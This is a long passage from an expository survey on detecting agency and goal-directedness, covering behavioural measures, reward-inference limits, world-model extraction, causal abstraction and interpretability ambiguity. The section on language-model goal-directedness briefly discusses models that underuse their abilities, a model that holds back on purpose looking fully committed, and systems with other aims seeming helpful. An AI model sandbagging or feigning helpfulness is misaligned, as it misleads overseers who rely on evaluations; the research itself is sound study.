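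The verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device hypotheses scored 64.49, where lower is better. This beat the 92.14 of agents with a single fixed goal but lost to the 30.30 of agents that could switch goals. If the method is generalized so that the device hypotheses include every possible program, weighted by its length, one of them is a planning routine with the goal written in. Because that routine has a fixed length, the device hypotheses can never score worse than the agent hypotheses by more than a fixed amount, however long the record grows. To address this, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for the time they take to run. But the planning in agent hypotheses would not be penalized, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they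 propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

An obvious objection is that the method also counts systems as agents when they take the best actions by accident. A clockwork toy that happened to trace the direct path to the balloon would get the same factor of 940, because the calculation uses only the path. A complete record would rule out this toy by showing that it misses when the balloon is moved or the toy starts in another corner. But the record can't rule out a system whose response to every input happens to be the best one, whatever produces those responses. Orseau and colleagues would presumably accept that such a system is an agent, since they define agency by which description is more useful to the observer.

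### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal-seeking hypothesis with random choice instead of a mechanical rule. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer nominates one or more variables D as decisions and proposes a utility function U. For each level of success that a system could have at U, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy with that level of success, since it assumes the least about how the system goes about it. They then find the one among these policies that best predicts what the system does:

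MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ ranges over the most-random policies. Pa_D is the set of direct causes of D, such as what the system sees when it decides, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The second logarithm is the score of a blind guess, so MEG measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than a blind guess does.

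With a single decision, the best predictor gives option d, after the system sees s, a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]), where β stands for how rational the system is. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best option.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best β is ln 2, because exp(ln 2) and exp(−ln 2) are 2 and ½, which gives odds of four to one. In base-2 logarithms, the score is

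0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report the score of about 0.28 bits as 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69. The score can also be read as the average evidence from one trial. Ten trials give about 2.8 bits on average, which favours a cheese-seeking mouse over a coin-flipping one by roughly seven to one.

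A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.28, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, reasoning that such consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They note that anyone who prefers a negative score can add a minus sign.

MEG compares behaviour with random choice, so it cannot identify a simple mechanism. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one gets the maximum score for pursuing a steady temperature, whereas Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline and it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. The rock in the pipe can also get the maximum score if an observer treats its size as a decision with eight options, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock "chooses" that option every time and scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, three times as much as a perfect mouse. If the observer treats the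 rock's size as fixed, there is no decision to score.

When the observer doesn't know the goal, an algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid where a program had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies succeed at an easier task and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score with an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed toward them. An observer who didn't know the designer's goal would therefore have inferred a narrower one.

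MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure can't always separate means from ends. If a system's decisions affect a target only through intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. For example, if a system has plans for next week and its decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Distant goals are therefore easier to notice, because evidence of them appears early, but a high score doesn't show what the system wants for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues can identify this in their experiments by cutting the link between the mouse's position and the cheese.

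The choice of variables can also make the measure uninformative. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. If the system's goal concerns a variable that the observer left out, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show that the system has no goals.

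### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they test MEG on three variations of the mouse:

- **No cheese.** The mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese.
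- **The stone.** A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its behaviour is again as good as any other.
- **The black hole.** A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. But the formula gives a score of 0 in all three cases, because every available policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is to choose blindly, so the goal predicts behaviour no better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 for any system whose decisions have no causal path to the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the proof may cover the stone and that the mouse without cheese scores 0. They reply that 0 is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours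 count as equally goal-directed toward the cheese. They are equal, but only because they all get the lowest score on the scale.

They doubt that the proof covers the black hole, because the mouse's choices lead to different squares before it falls in. If utility depends only on the fall, the calculation above still gives a score of 0, with or without a causal path. If the observer's utility function also counts the squares along the way, the score may be positive. In this respect Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how the observer sets up the model.

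The black hole also points to an oddity they do not mention, which is that the score measures how consistently the mouse chooses and is insensitive to how much the choice achieves. On the icy floor, a mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability p. If p is exactly one half, its choice makes no difference and it scores 0. If p is 0.501, a mouse that heads the right way 80 per cent of the time scores the full 0.28 bits, because β can be as large as necessary to make up for how little is at stake.

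The no-cheese case is a more serious problem if the mouse does want cheese. It might search every corner for cheese that isn't there, and MEG would still score it zero for wanting cheese. An observer with a complete record can avoid this mistake, because the record would include what the mouse does when there is cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise other objections that are harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether cream cheese would do. An observer could try each substitute, but must first think of it and decide whether it counts as a different outcome. They also point out that when two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's rule, and that the work needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

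### Unable or unwilling

A poor result may come from a capable system that isn't trying or from an incapable one that is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by estimating first what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

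For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm tall on average. If the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm but reaches only 16.5 cm, its GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by making the best use of its poor measurements.

The experiments used three to five simulated blocks, between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement was off by about 10 per cent, so a careful model would measure each block more than once. Everitt and colleagues first had each model only estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if its estimates of all the blocks had errors of the same size, and compared this with the towers it built when it had to measure the blocks first. In other tasks, the models divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal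 height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design, which lowered its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped in one test, but the model still fell far short of what it could do. Newer models have since replaced all of these, which date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and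 colleagues left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that held back equally on both would appear weak but fully committed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that successful behaviour becomes a weaker sign of a system's real aims as systems grow more capable, since a system with different aims may find it useful to seem helpful. Everitt and colleagues measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. If training has also taught the model to finish quickly, taking one measurement per block might be a sensible compromise between the two goals.

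Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory handle the stone and the black hole, because it takes the system's limits into account. For the stone, though, the actual, random and best possible results are all the same, so GD is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### One policy, many goals

Estimating ability separately works only if the observer knows what the system was trying to do in the easier tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who lacks that knowledge but already knows a person's complete policy and how the environment works, and so has nothing more to learn from watching. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's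 skills and biases. Any pair for which p(R) equals the observed policy fits the record perfectly.

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, because the planner can output the observed policy whatever the reward is. For example, a mouse that always goes toward the cheese may want cheese and be good at getting it. It may also want to avoid cheese but always do the opposite, or want nothing and run toward cheese by reflex.

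The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. They consider three absurd pairs:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
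- a planner that picks the smallest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

A program that generates a planner and reward fitting the record needs only one more step to produce the policy, which is to run the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. The shortest program for an absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. The argument requires a programming language that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages can.

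A separate problem is that if a planner and a reward function fit the record, they still fit it when both are reversed, and the reversed description is almost the same length. Choosing the simplest description therefore can't distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who wants its opposite and always acts against that desire.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much a person's offer for a box of chocolates shifts after they think of an irrelevant number, and why the effect differs for wine. They don't prove this, but simplicity would not be enough even if the explanations were equally long, because the observer still couldn't choose between them.

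Recording the person's behaviour in more situations wouldn't help, because all these pairs already predict the whole policy. The observer has to add an assumption about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents usually take the best action, and MacDermott and colleagues build their assumption into the form of their predicted policies. Even then, MEG gives the same score to U and −U. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and largely agree on them, which is presumably why the problem rarely comes up in daily life.

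Access to the internals would help exclude some of these pairs. An observer who found a routine for comparing outcomes, for example, could rule out a mere reflex. The reversed pair is harder to exclude, because if a program always picks the action with the lowest stored number, its code fits "it minimizes a cost" and "it reliably picks the worst reward" equally well.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

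Behaviour reveals more about what a system knows, at least when the observer can choose the system's goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, while attempts to infer a goal usually start from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues recover the model from a policy and goals.

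The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two available actions, that the agent sees the current state in full, that the probabilities of moving between states stay constant, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is any fixed, deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may consist of several steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth. The agent must be competent, which means that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works or was trained.

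The model consists of the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. To extract one of them, the observer offers the agent a bet. Suppose a mouse sets off to the right from the middle square of the ice and arrives in the right-hand square with probability 0.75, and the observer doesn't know this number. The agent's goal is to satisfy either of two conditions:

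- open with action *a*, then make the move 20 times and arrive on the right **at most k times**;
- open with action *b*, then make the move 20 times and arrive on the right **more than k times**.

The agent can't affect how often the mouse slips, so it can only open with the action that offers better odds. The observer repeats the offer with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At k = 14, the probability of more than 14 arrivals is 62 per cent, so a perfect agent opens with *b*. At k = 15, the probability of at most 15 arrivals is 59 per cent, so the agent switches to *a*. From this switch, the observer estimates the probability of an arrival as (15 − ½)/20 = 0.725. An agent that didn't know how slippery the ice was could not switch in the right place. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be.

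The theorem guarantees that the extracted probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Twenty attempts make a goal of depth 41, so for P = 0.75 and a perfect agent the error is at most about 0.10. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to 0.14, but 200 attempts bring it down to 0.04. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough goals. The agent may still know nothing about rare events, because the bound limits only the absolute error, which is tiny if the agent estimates zero for something that happens one time in ten thousand.

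The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the very next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the best two actions succeeded 99 and 98 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limits on the probabilities. Their proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so no record of choices can rule out any value of the probabilities.

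The extraction was tested on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Each one failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. With bets of depth 50, a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. These agents built an explicit model and planned with it, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

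An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns adaptation, which Kenton and colleagues test for. It implies that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, if two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until something breaks the link.

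The theorem has two limits as a way to tell whether a system contains an agent. First, it applies only to systems that accept goals as inputs. Nobody can give *E. coli* the goal of betting on the outcome of 20 tumbles, so the theorem does not show that the cell models its surroundings. Second, it proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the system uses it to plan. The original proof covers only fully observed environments and deterministic policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result.

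### The lookup table

A machine could behave exactly like an ideal agent just by looking up each action in an enormous table that lists the best one for every history and every goal. Orseau and colleagues' method would classify it as an agent, MEG would give it the highest possible score, and Richens and colleagues' procedure would extract an accurate world model from it. Yet the machine would never predict anything or compare two options. Whoever filled in the table would have done the predicting and comparing, much as the thermostat's designers did.

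Such a table is possible only for small tasks. If a system receives one of two signals at each step, there are 2^300 possible histories after 300 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The mouse that sees cheese needs only two entries, which tell it to go left if the cheese is on the left and right if it is on the right. The measures above give the same result for that table as for a mouse that thinks about cheese.

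Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and Wentworth (2022) took up the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. *Agent structure problem* states a conjecture, not yet formalised, that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. The word "probably" allows for exceptions such as the table. A proof would matter in practice because behaviour is easier to observe than structure. According to *Defining agents*, detecting an agent would probably involve finding where it represents its world model and its values, which is possible only if the system has the right structure.

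In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair asks under what conditions the inference from behaviour to agent structure holds, and whether those conditions correspond to anything that occurs naturally. Altair offers a loose formalism and acknowledges that there is not yet a theorem, or even a conjecture precise enough to be true or false.

One plausible condition for inferring a system's internal structure from its behaviour is a limit on its size. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* gives a sequence of numbers that begins 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. Each term after the first describes the digits of the one before it, so 21 becomes "one 2, one 1", or 1211. A program could print the first nine terms from a stored list or work them out from the rule, and the output would be the same. A short program that prints a thousand terms would have to use something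 like the rule, because the terms keep getting longer and a list of them would not fit. Similarly, a small system that behaves well in a vast number of situations can't have stored every answer separately.

A size limit excludes the table, but it doesn't establish that the remaining system is a planner with a goal. AlphaGo's policy network is far smaller than a table of all Go positions, and it plays at a high level without tree search. Its weights might contain something that works like a search or a large collection of rules of thumb that suit the game, and either would produce the same record of moves.

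## What full access leaves unsettled: the choice of description and the cost of the search

Full access lets an observer look inside AlphaGo's network for a search routine. The observer first has to decide what would count as finding one, and reading more variables does not settle that. Looking for the routine may then take more experiments than anyone can run.

### The thermostat under different frames

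In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. They adapt a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. Whether a thermostat meets each condition can depend on the observer's choices.

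An observer could draw the thermostat's boundary around only the sensor and switch, so that its output is an electrical signal, or include the heater, so that its output is heat. Abel and colleagues give a similar example from reinforcement learning, where the boundary could go around a whole neural network and its source of random numbers, or around only the last few layers. The agent's best policy can depend on which boundary the observer picks.

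Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In a model that contains only the temperature, the switch and the heater, the thermostat seems to be like the wall, because the temperature moves the switch. If the model also includes the designers, Kenton and colleagues' test finds an agent.

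A working thermostat appears to have the goal of keeping the room at 20°C. But one could say the same of a broken thermostat that always gives the output for 20°C, and Abel and colleagues add that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a principle from outside the system.

The thermostat also turns the heater on when the room cools. This is adaptation if any response to an input counts, but not if adaptation means changing the rule for responding, because the same reading always produces the same response. A system has to meet all four conditions to be an agent, so changing what counts as meeting one of them can reverse the verdict.

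### Relative like velocity, or arbitrary?

An answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train moves at 100 km/h relative to the platform and 0 km/h relative to the seat. Subtracting the train's velocity converts one figure into the other, and observers in both places agree on how fast the passenger is approaching the next station. Abel and colleagues borrow the language of reference frames from physics, but they call the choices behind a frame "arbitrary". They give no rule for converting a verdict from one frame to another and no quantity on which all frames agree. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

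The comparison with velocity works fairly well for boundaries and causal variables. Once an observer has chosen them, Kenton and colleagues' experiments have a definite result, whatever anyone thinks of the system. Jørgensen and colleagues also supply part of a conversion rule by specifying when a model with one agent makes the same predictions as a more detailed model with several.

Choosing what counts as a meaningful goal or as adaptation is a different kind of choice, because it determines what a word means. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts may agree on everything it does but mean different things by "adapt", and they can settle the matter by saying which meaning they intend. Physicists in different frames, by contrast, agree on what velocity means and still measure different values. Abel and colleagues count both kinds of choice as parts of a frame, which makes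 agency look more relative than it is.

The claim about the source of action is only that, in some cases, two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers. This rules out a test that works without any frame, but some systems may still count as agents in every plausible frame. A person who can learn about changes and respond to them is a good candidate. An observer could test a system in many frames and report how often the verdict changes, although someone would still have to decide which frames are plausible.

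Several rules for choosing a frame already exist, and each has a known weakness:

- **Usefulness.** Dennett's intentional stance suggests choosing the frame that best predicts or explains the system. The answer then depends on what the observer wants to predict and can afford to calculate.
- **Simplicity.** As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, this cannot tell a goal from its opposite.
- **Maximum entropy.** MacDermott and colleagues use this rule to score a proposed goal, but the observer still has to choose the variables.

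Researchers have proposed defining boundaries as cuts in a graph or as Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that screen off the inside of a system from the outside. Others have tried to derive boundaries from the dynamics of cellular automata. Abel and colleagues consider it unclear which rules are defensible.

### The rock that runs every program

If an observer may group physical states in any way, almost any object seems to contain almost any computation, including a planner. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out in detail. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

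A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Suppose we watch one from 12:00 to 12:07 and call all its states during the first minute s₁, those during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just like an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input.

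Searle similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to physical systems rather than discover it in them.

Chalmers replied that a real implementation has to support counterfactuals. Whenever the system is in state A, however it got there, it must go on to B. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee that B would have followed if a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03. An automaton also has rules for states that do not come up on a given run, and the rock's history doesn't show whether the rock would follow them. An observer with full access can check such rules by putting the system into each state and running it.

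Requiring the right counterfactuals to hold turned out to be too weak a condition. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each position of the dial begins a separate series, and the observer can label the states in it however the automaton requires. Every transition is then reliable, including those that would have occurred with the dial in another position. Chalmers used this construction to prove that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

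Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Chalmers compared a device that outputs zero whatever it receives with a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero. If the device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, an observer can label each possible record with the state that the program would have reached. The device then counts as running the program, although the observer did all the prime testing when choosing the labels. With labels of this kind, an observer could also find a planner in the giant lookup table, which never compares two options.

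Chalmers's solution was to treat the automaton's state as a list of components, each of which must match a separate physical region. The observer must also be able to vary the regions independently and get the right effect every time. Few objects have the structure to match a complex automaton in this way.

Not everyone accepted the reply. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a program. This claim matters less to an observer who can rerun the system with different inputs, because a single run is only part of the evidence. Searle granted that a tighter definition could probably stop everything from counting as a computer, but said computation would still depend on an outside interpretation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes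 an argument that even a full set of counterfactuals does not rule out unwanted mappings if the observer may define states arbitrarily.

The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* shows what is wrong with such mappings: by the same logic, a list of whole numbers runs any program, because step 1 corresponds to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on. This mapping only lists the steps of the computation. The post suggests using computational complexity to distinguish mappings like this from those that do not have to carry out the computation themselves.

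### Matching a network to an algorithm

The same problem arises when researchers try to identify the algorithm inside a neural network. Many of them use causal abstraction, which treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models and checks whether they respond alike to matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

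τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same state as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

The main example is a task with four objects. The algorithm checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. Given a circle, a circle, a square and a triangle, it finds that the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so it answers no. If an experimenter replaces the result for the second pair with "match", copied from another run, the algorithm answers yes. The experimenter then copies the corresponding part of the network's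 activity from that other run into the original run and checks whether the network also changes its answer to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

For this test, the experimenter must know which part of the network's activity stands for "the second pair matches". In earlier experiments on a trained network, Geiger and others found no group of neurons that played this role. After rotating the space of activations, they did find weighted combinations of neurons that played it. Chalmers's requirement of separate physical regions would therefore have excluded a network that passes the test under a simple change of coordinates.

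Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer of the network loses information about the input;
- some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output;
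- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The result resembles Chalmers's example of the device that records its inputs. If no layer loses information, the activity in every layer is a complete record of the input, and a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can select whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger version of the argument about rocks and walls.

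Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the name of a recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and picks the recipient's name. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched the models perfectly, even when their weights were still random. Models with random weights could not do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem. The map is itself a trained neural network, and the algorithm was evidently in the map.

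The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In the task with four objects, one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested never matched on much more than half of the swaps. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

### What it costs to restrict the map

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which leave little room for the map to do the computation itself. With linear maps, the match for the largest language model improved during training along with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. This restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that clearly store the symbols non-linearly, so a search limited to linear maps could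 miss an algorithm that the network does implement. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear result in their own experiment but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, so even linear maps may have learned part of the answer.

Another restriction is that the map must work on inputs that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complicated map on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues make this requirement central. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map at all, because the map shows how to control the network, but they think a good explanation should also predict new behaviour. A child who solves the four-object task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing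 up and down. A map that fits only the original examples gives no reason to expect this kind of generalisation.

This test is probably the most useful one for finding an agent, because the point of finding a goal or a planner is to predict what the system will do next. The observer must also judge which new inputs belong to the same task. If a supposed planner fails on an unfamiliar maze, the observer may have been wrong about the planner, or the maze may be outside the range where it works.

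### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. Shagrir, writing about Chalmers's theory, discusses how one physical system can implement several automata at once. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two models can have more than one valid map between them. Exact agreement between two models under matching interventions also need not show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

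Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations of a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to calculate XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

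The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In one search, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by dividing its activity into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent readings. In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The two searches together found 45,702 explanations of the network that passed the tests.

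This total somewhat exaggerates how much the explanations differ, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different explanations. But the explanations also differed in the algorithm they described. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off at about four gates. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one candidate.

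Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation and accepting any that lets people predict and control the network well enough. An observer may not need a unique explanation to decide whether a network contains an agent. If every surviving explanation included a step that compares the outcomes of different actions, it would matter little that they placed it in different neurons. But if only some included this step, the question would remain open. A large network has far too many explanations for anyone to find out which is the case by listing them.

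### What no general procedure can decide

Even after choosing a description, an observer may be unable to find out whether it applies. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

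Suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it steers a simulated mouse to the cheese. For any unrelated program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q first and steers the mouse to the cheese once Q has finished. The new program reaches the cheese only if Q eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q. The same argument works for any definition of agency based only on what a program does, as long as a program that runs forever without acting does not count as an agent.

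Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from analysing a particular program, or from building a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". It also doesn't apply to systems with a fixed, finite number of states, which include any real computer whose memory cannot grow. If such a system is deterministic and receives no input, it returns to an earlier state after at most as many steps as it has states, then repeats the same loop forever. An observer can therefore learn everything it will ever do by running it until a state repeats. If the system does receive input, the observer can try every combination of state and input, so the obstacle is the number of combinations.

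### Counting the experiments

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1, which varies one variable while holding the rest fixed, shows how quickly this number grows. To find out whether a variable W directly affects another variable V, a single setting of the rest isn't enough, because W might matter only in certain circumstances. With n variables that each take two values, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs to test and 2^(n−2) settings of the remaining variables for each pair, so the total number of comparisons is

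n(n − 1) × 2^(n−2).

The mouse on the ice has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms. If each had only two settings, this would make 480 comparisons.

| Variables | Comparisons | Time at 1,000 comparisons a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 480 | half a second |
| 20 | 99,614,720 | 28 hours |
| 40 | about 429 trillion | about 13,600 years |

One experiment can serve several comparisons, so 20 variables require only about 10.5 million different experiments. If the system is random, the experimenter has to repeat each one many times. The procedure can move on as soon as it finds one setting in which W makes a difference, but it has to try every setting to establish that there is no arrow. Showing that a mechanism responds therefore usually takes fewer experiments than showing that it never does, and a verdict that a system contains no agent requires the latter.

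Kenton and colleagues note that faster procedures exist, but most require extra assumptions. The most helpful assumption is that each variable has few direct causes. In a circuit, for example, each gate depends only on the few wires that enter it. If 20 variables have three direct causes each and the experimenter can read from the wiring which three, each arrow requires trying four settings of the other two causes. The total is 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 comparisons instead of 100 million.

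Even without a wiring diagram, a limit of three causes greatly shortens the search. The experimenter can set the other variables at random. If V is deterministic and W affects it, each random setting has at least a one in four chance of revealing the effect. After 50 random settings, the chance of missing it is less than one in a million. Testing all 380 pairs this way takes 19,000 comparisons.

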